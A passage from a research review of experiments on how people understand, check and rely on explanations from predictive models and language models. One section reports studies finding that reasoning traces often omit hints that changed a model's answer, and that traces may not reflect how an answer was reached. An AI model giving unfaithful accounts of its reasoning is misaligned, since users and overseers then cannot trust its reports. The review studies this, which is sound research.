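The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking users for their own estimates first, and hiding a model's workings until users ask to see them. They also note that they tested one linear model on laypeople. A professional valuer might notice a third bathroom immediately, whether or not the model's coefficients were shown.

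### Better answers about the model, but not about its errors

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) looked at several kinds of understanding separately. Their 112 participants judged whether people in US census data earned more than $100,000 a year, adjusted for inflation. They gave a first answer, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw the model's confidence, and a third saw both of these and how reliable the model was for each of the two possible answers. The fourth saw all of this plus two SHAP charts, one showing how each input affected that prediction and the other showing each input's average effect overall.

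After 12 practice cases and 16 test cases, everyone answered nine questions about the model.

| Test | Questions | Result with SHAP charts, compared with the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important inputs overall | 2 | Better |
| Most important input for one person | 1 | Better: 64.3% right, against nobody in any other group |
| Changes that would alter the prediction | 2 | Better |
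| Simulation | 2 | Better |
| Error detection | 2 | No significant difference |

Showing only the confidence and reliability figures improved none of these scores. The what-if result is notable because the charts did not show the effect of changing an input. People had to infer it from the contributions they had seen.

Some of the SHAP group's advantage may come from how the researchers selected participants. People in that group had to answer at least two of three questions about the charts correctly to stay in the study. The other groups had no such test, so the SHAP group may have contained more careful readers, although that could hardly explain a gap of 64.3% to zero.

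Papantonis and Belle think error detection did not improve because every group had already practised it by judging the model's predictions throughout the experiment. The test had two questions and a typical group had fewer than 30 people, so the test could also have missed a modest improvement.

The final answers about income show a similar pattern. The model was right in 75% of cases. All three groups that saw its confidence did significantly better than that, but the SHAP charts did not improve accuracy further. When both the person and the model were confident, people in the SHAP group became slightly less accurate after seeing the model's output, possibly because they relied on it too much.

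These charts explained predictions in general. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, designed an explanation specifically for large errors. They worked with Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer whose analysts forecast store sales. About 4% of the model's forecasts were badly wrong. LIME did little to explain these errors because it selected much the same inputs for good and bad forecasts. It selected advertising costs 18.8% of the time for bad forecasts and 18.7% for good ones.

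The new explanation was a table of the five most important inputs. It listed the store's value for each input, the range in which the model usually made reasonable forecasts, and whether higher values went with higher sales. For example, one store had 9,628 contracted staff hours, while the model's forecasts were usually reasonable between 4,140 and 6,565.

The study had 75 participants from the company and the University of Amsterdam, and 44 of them saw these tables. In the simulation task, they predicted whether a forecast would have a large error, because guessing sales in the millions would have been too hard. On each of two questions, 84.1% answered correctly. On a third, about how to change the inputs to get a reasonable forecast, 75.0% did. They also agreed more strongly than the other 31 participants that they understood why the model made large errors, but they did not trust the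 model more or support its use more. This is not necessarily a failure, because understanding why a model makes errors does not give people a reason to trust it more.

The evidence that understanding improved comes from self-ratings. Lucic and colleagues could not give the simulation task to the people without tables because its questions confused such participants in early trials. The researchers also recruited one group after the other instead of assigning people at random.

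The participants' task was close to error detection, because they had to predict a large error. But the method explains errors only after the real sales are known, and its warning signs are weak. All five inputs were out of range in 48% of the badly wrong forecasts, but also in 24% of the reasonable ones. Out of 10,000 forecasts, about 400 would be badly wrong. All five inputs would be out of range in 192 of those and in 2,304 of the 9,600 reasonable forecasts, so an analyst who expected a large error whenever this happened would be right about 8% of the time. People can therefore read such a table correctly and still be unable to tell which forecasts will fail.

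### When people think they understand

Self-ratings can miss real differences in understanding. In the income experiment, people with SHAP charts did far better on the test than people who saw only predictions, but they did not rate their understanding significantly higher. Papantonis and Belle suggest that people who saw only predictions assumed the model reasoned as they did.

Ratings can also stay the same while people learn. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied 43 people with no technical knowledge of AI, 12 of them alone and 31 in eight groups. The participants learned about an algorithm built to predict Austrian job-seekers' chances of finding work but never used by the public employment agency. The researchers offered them 36 cards, each with a question and a short answer about the data, the calculation, how job counsellors would use the system or the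 reasons for introducing it.

Participants then answered four questions about Harald, a fictional job-seeker. In one, a simulation task, they predicted whether the system would rate his chances as high, medium or low. The others were about whether he could correct his data, what support he would get and whether he could appeal. People working alone got about three of the four right on average, and people in groups got about two. Those working alone often calculated Harald's exact score, whereas every group made an educated guess. Working alone may have helped people concentrate, but 11 of the 12 people who did so had been to university, compared with only about half of those in groups.

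Participants rated their understanding on a five-point scale before and after using the cards. The rating stayed the same for 20 people, rose for 12 and fell for 11. Yet participants said in conversation they understood the system better. One person, who gave the same rating both times, called their understanding "much more informed now than the first superficial one". Schmude and colleagues conclude that people judged themselves against the information available to them, so their standard rose as they learned more. But participants answered the questions about Harald only once, so the evidence that they learned comes from what they said.

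Overconfidence is a greater danger for someone checking an analysis. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people know what an explanation leaves out. Their 200 participants, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, saw explanations of a model that predicted the risk of chronic disease. There were four kinds:

- a bar chart of how important each input was overall
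- a map of how the prediction changed with two of the inputs
- a counterfactual
- the full model, as an equation or a decision tree

For each one, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement but not the other. On the statements it settled, people were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full model. They did much worse on the other statements, for which the right answer was always "cannot infer". The best result was 39%, with the counterfactual. On average, people chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times out of eight, although it was the right answer four times.

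The bar chart, for example, might show that glucose mattered most to the model. It did not show whether a higher value of any input raised or lowered the predicted risk, but many people thought it did. These people were more confident in their answers than those who recognised the chart's limits. The same was true of the full model, but there was no significant difference for the map or the counterfactual.

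One of the statements was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. People who know that obesity is linked to diabetes could reasonably believe this, and they may well have been right about the model, but they were wrong to think that the chart showed it. This matters in data analysis because a reader can take a chart as confirmation of something it doesn't show. Data scientists misread such plots too.

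The results of Xuan and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. The counterfactual was hard to understand, and people were least likely to draw conclusions from it that it didn't support. But the full model was just as hard to understand, and people did not recognise its limits significantly better than those of the two easier charts.

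### Simulation studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies apply simulation tasks to language models, and many replace human participants with software because large experiments with people are hard to run. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model reads a task description and examples of another model's predictions, then predicts that model's outputs on new examples. The researchers can add explanations to see whether they improve its predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains one model to predict another's outputs and scores an explanation by how much it improves those predictions.

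*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare feature attributions put into words with rationales that language models write for their own answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that, in such comparisons, the rationales have made a model's behaviour substantially easier to predict. It also cites a 2025 finding that explanations help more on tasks that require skill than on tasks that require knowledge.

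However, a capable language model can do well on a simulation task without using the explanation, as can a person who knows the subject. Even when software uses an explanation well, that is weak evidence that people will. In the apartment experiments, everyone could see the number of bathrooms, but people who also saw the coefficients used that number less.

Some recent studies still test people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests its title question with both human users and language models. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied whether explanations were correct and asked people which of two categories an AI would choose. An incorrect explanation, it points out, can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature. It also treats helping people predict the AI as a minimum requirement for an explanation, and cautions that success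 in prediction may not carry over to decisions that people and AI make together. These newer studies extend simulation to more kinds of model and explanation, but they do not overturn the apartment experiments' finding that people can get better at predicting a model without getting better at using it.

### Predicting a mistake without recognising it

Simulation scores measure how well people predict a model's outputs, including its mistakes. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), people tried to predict which species an image classifier would choose for a picture of a bird. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the classifier's choice, even when the classifier was wrong. A person therefore did not need to know the species to predict a mistake, and knowing it did not guarantee a correct prediction.

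In the earlier example, the model is right on 90 of 100 yes/no questions. Someone who has learned exactly how the model works but knows nothing about the subject can predict all 100 outputs, which is a perfect simulation score, but can't tell which ten to overrule. Someone who knows every answer but nothing about the model gets a simulation score of only 90%, but can correct all ten mistakes after seeing the model's outputs.

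Knowing how a model works is most useful in combination with knowledge of the subject. Fok and Weld accepted that faithful explanations might help people learn a model's limits, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues learned their model's limits this way when they designed their experiments. They saw from the coefficients that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom and knew that a third bathroom adds far less to a one-bedroom apartment, so they chose apartments that the model would overprice. Participants who saw the same coefficients could predict the inflated price but were less likely than other participants to correct it.

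## Experiments on reliance when a predictive model explains itself

A person can predict what a model will do and still accept its mistakes, so researchers also test how people use a model's output. In these reliance experiments, participants make a decision themselves, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, and researchers compare that decision with the known answer.

In most of the experiments, researchers recruit members of the public online, randomly assign some of them to see explanations, and give everyone a few dozen cases. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so a reliable difference between them is an effect of the explanation. But these experiments only measure the effect on single decisions made in the first half-hour or so with an unfamiliar system. Few participants are experts, a mistake costs them a small bonus at most, and they never use the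 system long enough to learn where it fails. A loan officer who has worked with one model for a year might respond differently to the same explanation.

### Predictions about people and forests

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), compared people who had no AI help, people who saw an AI's predictions, and people who saw the predictions with explanations. Half of the 300 participants judged from census records whether someone had a high income, and the other half judged whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The explanations were if-then rules called anchors, which list a few details of a case that almost always determine the model's prediction, whatever the other details are. A made-up example is "if married and a graduate, then high income". Everyone judged 50 cases and learned the right answer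 after each one. The income model was right about 84% of the time and the reoffending model about 69%.

When predicting income, people who saw the AI's predictions did better than people who didn't, but adding the rules made no significant difference (p = 0.28). When predicting reoffending, none of the three groups did significantly better than another. People working alone were right 63.7% of the time, so a model with 69% accuracy could help them only a little. In both tasks, people followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its errors, but the rules did not measurably improve that ability. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help scored higher than the AI, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanations.

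On the income task, people who saw predictions with rules did clearly better than people who had no AI. The researchers point out that without a group that saw predictions alone, they could easily have credited the rules with a gain that came from the predictions.

Wang and Yin (*Are Explanations Helpful?*, 2021) asked whether the effect of an explanation depends on its kind and on what people already know. They had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 predict whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. For each of 32 cases, people made a prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final one. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw one of four kinds: the overall importance of each input, each input's contribution to that prediction, similar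 cases, or a counterfactual.

Wang and Yin put each explanation through three tests:

- **Understanding:** do people know more about how the model works?
- **Awareness of uncertainty:** do they recognise when the model is unsure?
- **Trust calibration:** do they avoid trusting the model too much or too little?

In the forest task, many of the explanations passed none of the tests. In the reoffending task, feature contributions passed more tests than the other explanations. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust in that task. An extended version of the study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), reports three experiments and includes a more complex model. Feature contributions still did well when people knew the subject.

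This makes sense if people judge an explanation by comparing it with their own beliefs. Someone who sees that a defendant's earlier arrests raised the predicted risk can ask whether they raised it too much, but someone who doesn't know how altitude affects spruce trees can't judge its contribution to a prediction in the same way. The two tasks also used different data and models, so knowledge may not be the only reason the results differed. Familiarity with a subject also doesn't guarantee good judgement. In the earlier experiment, people who predicted reoffending without AI were right only 63.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

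The two studies differ on whether explanations help people predict reoffending. One possible reason is that an anchor lists the details that determined a prediction but not their weights, so people have less to disagree with. Another is that Wang and Yin could detect smaller effects because they had about 150 people for each kind of explanation, while Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 in each group.

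### When the AI is no better than the person

Several earlier experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in eight such results, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with help from an AI that scored 87.0%. When the AI is that much better than the person, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their scores.

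Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In two tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The AI classified 84% of the 50 reviews in each set correctly, and people in pilot studies classified 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly. The third task used 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. In the review tasks, they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

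One group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer with its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations, of three kinds:

- **One-sided:** evidence for the AI's answer only.
- **Two-sided:** evidence for the AI's answer and for the next most likely one.
- **Adaptive:** one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it was not.

For the reviews, the evidence was either highlighted words that LIME had picked out or phrases that one of the researchers had chosen. For the LSAT, it was short written arguments based on a preparation book.

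People and AI together did better than either alone in all three tasks, which is rare in this field. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with one-sided explanations. None of the explanations produced a significant further gain in any task. In the beer and LSAT tasks, one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These two effects can easily cancel out. With 42 correct AI answers and eight wrong ones, a gain of one percentage point on the correct answers roughly offsets a loss of five points on the wrong ones.

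People did not score significantly higher on the reviews when a researcher had chosen the highlighted phrases, but they found the AI's help more useful. For beer reviews, 70% of people who saw adaptive explanations written by a person rated the help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The gap was similar for book reviews and wider for the LSAT.

Explanations may have had little to add because people could already see the AI's confidence. In each review task, the AI made seven of its eight mistakes on the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest, so a person could concentrate on those and usually accept the rest. The AI made the eighth mistake with high confidence, and highlighting the words that supported its wrong answer was unlikely to help a person find it.

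Book reviews were an exception to the pattern of persuasion. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw a one-sided explanation were about five percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. If so, explaining a wrong answer does the most harm when people are unsure of the right one.

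### Following the AI on the wrong questions

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to the LSAT answers from Bansal and colleagues' study. People in every group followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this excess, the reliance loss, lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the lost performance was discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. This suggests that making people more sceptical, the obvious remedy for overreliance, would not address the main problem.

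Guo and colleagues also found that explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. People working with the AI did better than either the AI or people alone, but they achieved only a small part of the improvement possible in principle. This comparison uses the upper estimate of the rational benchmark, but the lower estimate led to the same conclusions.

General advice to trust the AI less would have gained these participants almost nothing. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations should show when the AI's recommendations tend to be right, whereas LIME and SHAP describe only how the model reached them. In the house-price example, such an explanation would tell the valuer that the model is often wrong about large old houses, as well as what size and age contributed to the estimate.

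### Mazes with visible mistakes

The clearest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from five maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who were testing their theory that people check an AI's answer when the benefit justifies the effort. Participants identified which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. In most of the experiments, some people saw only the AI's chosen exit, while others also saw its route. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

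| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted route | 340 | The route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
| Route highlighted on the maze or written out as steps | 340 | Less overreliance with the highlighted route |
| How obvious the route made a mistake | 286 | Less overreliance when the mistake was easier to see |
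| Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct answer | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| Difficulty of the maze and of the explanation | 76 | People valued explanations more when mazes were hard and explanations were easy to follow |

The first three experiments shared many participants, so 731 people took part in total.

The small mazes measured 10 squares by 10 and the largest 50 by 50. A small maze takes little effort to solve, so a highlighted route saves hardly any work. In the largest mazes, people who were shown the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. The researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison, but such a gain is unusual in experiments where people and AI are about equally good.

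The second experiment separated the content of an explanation from the effort of using it. A list of steps such as "left, up, right" describes the same route as a highlighted line, but a reader has to follow it square by square. People who saw the list accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, so the list neither reduced nor increased overreliance. This counts against the idea that any explanation makes an AI more persuasive.

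In the third experiment, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, which made the AI's mistake hard to miss. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people do not follow an AI when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

These experiments show that overreliance is not inevitable, but the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. Whenever the AI chose the wrong exit, the researchers drew its route through a wall, so every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. Feature attributions rarely contain such proof, as the earlier leaking-roof case illustrates. The results therefore support Fok and Weld's view, that an explanation has to make the answer checkable, as much as they support the theory about effort.

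The effect of higher pay does not show which theory is better, because a person who wants the larger bonus can solve any maze with enough patience, even without a highlighted route. Patience is not enough to work out the right answer to a loan forecast, but it is for some analytic work. An analyst can often check a total against its parts, or count the rows before and after two tables are joined. An explanation that displays those figures together would make the check quicker.

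### Similar cases or feature scores

To study how people use explanations, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions. Half of the participants judged whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from short online biographies. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone and later judged the same cases with the AI. With the AI, they saw feature scores from LIME for eight cases, and for the other eight they saw the two most similar cases from the model's training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on three of every eight.

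When the explanations were feature scores, people accepted too many wrong predictions and did no better than they had alone. They accepted fewer wrong predictions when the explanations were similar cases, and did better than either the AI or people working alone.

In the recordings, participants overruled the AI for three main reasons: they had a strong view of the right answer, they disagreed with the importance of some detail, or they saw signs that the AI was unreliable on that case. One participant ignored the AI's prediction about a truck driver because they knew that drivers who haul private goods can earn good money. Feature scores seemed to interfere with this kind of independent judgement, especially in the biographies, where coloured highlights covered the text. One person complained that the highlights made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading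 the biography. Examples of similar cases appeared separately, so participants could form their own view before consulting them.

Similar cases also gave people new evidence, such as the true income of a similar person. If the AI had been wrong about that person, people had reason to doubt its current prediction. Copying the true answers of the most similar cases would have been right only 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for professions, so the examples did not simply give the answer away. Still, the benefit may have come partly from the extra evidence rather than from a better understanding of the model.

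Wang and Yin had found the opposite in their experiments, where feature contributions did more for appropriate reliance than similar cases did. However, Wang and Yin selected cases with differing true outcomes, while Chen and colleagues took the two nearest ones. The participants also differed. Most of those who thought aloud had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI. Talking through each decision may also have made them pay more attention. Each person saw only three wrong predictions with each kind of explanation, or 78 per kind across the 26 people, so the comparison of accuracy is much less certain than in the larger experiment. The recordings are more valuable as evidence of how explanations can disrupt a person's own judgement.

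### How long people look at explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare explanation formats and found that many participants had barely looked at the explanations. Their analysis covers 283 people who each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each detail about the student in a highlighted table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

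People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer to show that they were paying attention. Among people who had passed a standard attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

That figure probably exaggerates how inattentive people were. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer was correct and the AI agreed with it, so nobody had much reason to read further. Across the experiment, people made their final choice in about half the time when the AI agreed with them. They took about twice as long with highlighting than with no explanation, three times as long with a bar chart and four times as long with text, though some of the extra time with text was spent just reading the paragraph.

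Slower decisions were not more accurate either. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. People probably spent longer on the harder cases, so this does not mean that reading made their answers worse. Overall, their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases, or about 73%.

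Some experiments may have found that explanations had no effect because participants spent little time reading them. Alufaisan and colleagues found that people who saw rules with the AI's predictions took no meaningful extra time to decide. If only 40% of people in such an experiment read the explanations, and reading them improved accuracy by five percentage points, the whole group would improve by only two points, which an experiment with 50 people in each group would probably miss. Such experiments measure the effect of offering an explanation, which could be smaller than the effect of reading one.

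Inattention explains the harmful effects less well. People who ignored an explanation entirely would make the same decisions as people who never saw one, but in Bansal and colleagues' beer and LSAT tasks, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Some participants may have found the explanations persuasive. Others may have reacted to the mere presence of an explanation, as Buçinca and colleagues suggested.

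### Making people think before they accept an answer

Buçinca and colleagues designed their cognitive forcing functions, such as the 30-second wait, to prevent such quick acceptance. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations shown immediately with the AI's suggestion. But Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the designs also made people less likely to accept correct suggestions. People also tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose the design its users preferred could end up with worse decisions.

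Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested more ways of encouraging thought. Their 108 participants each answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with the suggestion and one of six additions, each shown to 18 people. The additions were a text explanation, a visual explanation, confidence levels, a request for the person's feedback, questions from the AI, and a chart of how well the person and the AI had done so far.

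The table shows how people's answers changed after they saw the AI's suggestion.

| Person's answer before → after | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1,131 | 109 |
| Wrong → right | 200 | 19 |
| Right → wrong | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong → wrong | 281 | 264 |
| Total | 1,674 | 486 |

The researchers emphasise overreliance, and people did abandon 94 of the 203 correct answers on which the AI disagreed with them, keeping 54% (their relative self-reliance). But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 200 of 481 cases, or 42% (their relative AI reliance), and stayed wrong in the other 281. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, while the AI alone would have scored 77.5%. In this experiment, people lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, so additions that only made them more suspicious could have led them to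 reject even more good advice.

Of the six additions, confidence levels had the clearest benefit, significantly improving accuracy (p = 0.004). The requests for feedback and the AI's questions, which demanded more thought, did not significantly improve it. The paper's abstract lists text explanations among the additions that helped, but its results section lists visual ones. Groups of 18 are also too small to rule out moderate effects. Everyone was answering the same question for the third time, so some of the improvement may have come from having another chance to think.

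Confidence levels also did well in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where adding explanations brought no significant improvement. They take almost no effort to read and, if accurate, show when the AI is likely to be right or wrong, which is the information Guo and colleagues found people lacked. However, confidence levels cannot reveal errors that the model makes with high confidence, and those produced by neural networks are often badly calibrated. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their AI's confidence before showing it to participants.

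### Telling people about a model's weaknesses

Another approach is to tell people in advance how a model can fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK and a model that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. For each of 15 images, people saw the model's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the image areas that most influenced the prediction. They rated how much they trusted the prediction and estimated how accurate it was, and good estimates earned a bonus.

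Before they began, one group learned about the scores but saw no example predictions. The second group saw examples in which the model was confident, the third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image, or changing its brightness, could greatly change the prediction even though the skin lesion was the same.

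The researchers then measured how closely people's ratings matched the model's actual performance. Only the information about the weakness reliably affected this match, and only for ratings of individual predictions, not for general trust in the system. Ratings did not become better calibrated as people worked through the 15 images. The particular images people saw affected calibration much more than what they had learned beforehand.

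These results concern trust rather than reliance, because participants rated the predictions without having to diagnose anything themselves. A person who rates a doubtful prediction lower might still act on it. Participants also had trouble telling the ratings apart, and gave similar answers about their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy.

The timing and detail of a warning may also matter. The warning that helped in the apartment experiments appeared with the apartment that the model had overpriced. People who learn at the start that blurring can mislead a skin-cancer model still have to work out which of the 15 images blurring has affected.

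## Experiments with language models that state their reasons

Explanations of predictive models usually take the form of scores, rules or similar cases. A language model can explain an answer in sentences, whose reasoning a reader can check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked people whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Some participants saw the wrong answer, "yes", with a paragraph that gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. The first figure is about half the second, so a reader who compares them can reject the answer.

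The same fluency can persuade a reader who doesn't do the division. The text may also have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer. Language models write a reasoning trace before the answer, but a rationale can come afterwards, and from a different model. Many products show neither the full trace nor a separate rationale. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give users what appears to be a summary of the trace.

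Users often treat a model's explanations as an account of its reasoning. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and nine thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Some pointed to the step-by-step layout and others to the cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed.

### Does the trace show what produced the answer?

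Researchers cannot look up a model's real reasons for an answer, so they add a known one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful reasoning trace should mention the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues, tested two models from early 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a trace's length does not show that it is complete.

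*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. The hints changed 10,276 answers in total, and models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of their changed answers. Training method predicted a model's acknowledgment rate better than size did. Low faithfulness is therefore not inherent to reasoning models, but users cannot easily tell how faithful their model is.

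Young found that models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user. An analyst who mentions that they expect a price cut to have raised sales may be giving a hint of this kind, and the trace may not show that it influenced the result. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an analyst who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

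These percentages depend on who or what classifies the cases. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also covers only one kind of unfaithfulness, the failure to mention a known influence.

A trace can leave out nothing important and still be hard to interpret, because its text does not show which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by letting a model finish the same solution many times, from just before the step and from just after it:

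Importance of a step = chance of reaching the original answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry solution, the model twice checked for a mistake. The first check was a general remark about the problem setup and changed nothing. The second questioned the position of one point and raised the chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct, from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42. The two checks look equally important in the text. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps by reading the solution, did much worse than the best result possible given the noise in the measurements. Du and colleagues tested small models on mathematics and did not ask people to judge the steps, so human readers might do better.

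Researchers can also test a trace by altering it and seeing whether the answer changes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) urges anyone who uses traces as evidence of reasoning to check that the traces represent the model's decision process. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) instead compares the trace with the model's internal activity. Its detector outperformed earlier methods on two benchmarks, but the paper warns against treating the output as a true account of the model's behaviour.

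Fok and Weld would say that none of this matters much for a single decision, as long as the text lets the reader verify the answer. Researchers have given people explanations with known flaws to test whether they do verify it.

### Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a model's verdict on whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable, along with one explanation. They took sound explanations and introduced a single flaw into some of them by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error.

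People reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so a missing step raised the rate by only 24 percentage points, less than half the increase for either of the other flaws.

People who missed a planted flaw in an explanation agreed with the verdict almost as much (an average of 4.08 on a seven-point scale) as people who had read a sound explanation (4.21). Those who spotted the flaw averaged 3.30. Park and colleagues do not claim to know whether noticing the flaw lowered their agreement or whether people who already disagreed looked harder for flaws.

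Confident wording made readers less critical. When the researchers added words such as "definitely" and "obvious", the share of people who reported an error fell from 47.0% to 40.5%. Average trust stayed at 2.70 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected this effect.

Moral judgements are an unusual test because people can reasonably disagree about the right verdict, and some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to need stating. Asking people directly about errors probably also made them more alert than they would be in ordinary use. But missing steps were the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found in unaltered explanations from six models. Software struggled to detect them too. A model told specifically to look for missing steps found 90% of them but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

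A missing step alone can make a data analysis wrong. In Yan and colleagues' audit, an agent dropped a year of data without producing any contradiction that a reader could find.

### Explanations compared with sources

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues compared the effects of explanations and links to sources. Each of 308 people answered eight yes/no questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer. The assistant's answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

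| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of people's accuracy when the assistant was right and when it was wrong. The questions had surprising answers, which is why people with no support accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. Explanations made people accept both kinds more often. Sources alone made people accept correct answers more often and wrong ones less often.

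However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link to a source. When the assistant was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open any. Part of that gap may exist because careful people open more links. The experiment also used real, mostly accurate sources, whereas language models sometimes cite sources that are inaccurate or don't exist.

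Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. People wanted to ask one 71.4% of the time when a correct answer came alone, but 28.2% of the time when it came with an explanation.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, including the one about Brazil, contradicted themselves and the answers they accompanied. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance, each on a different question, so the questions may explain some of the difference.

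### Checking a table that a model has filled in

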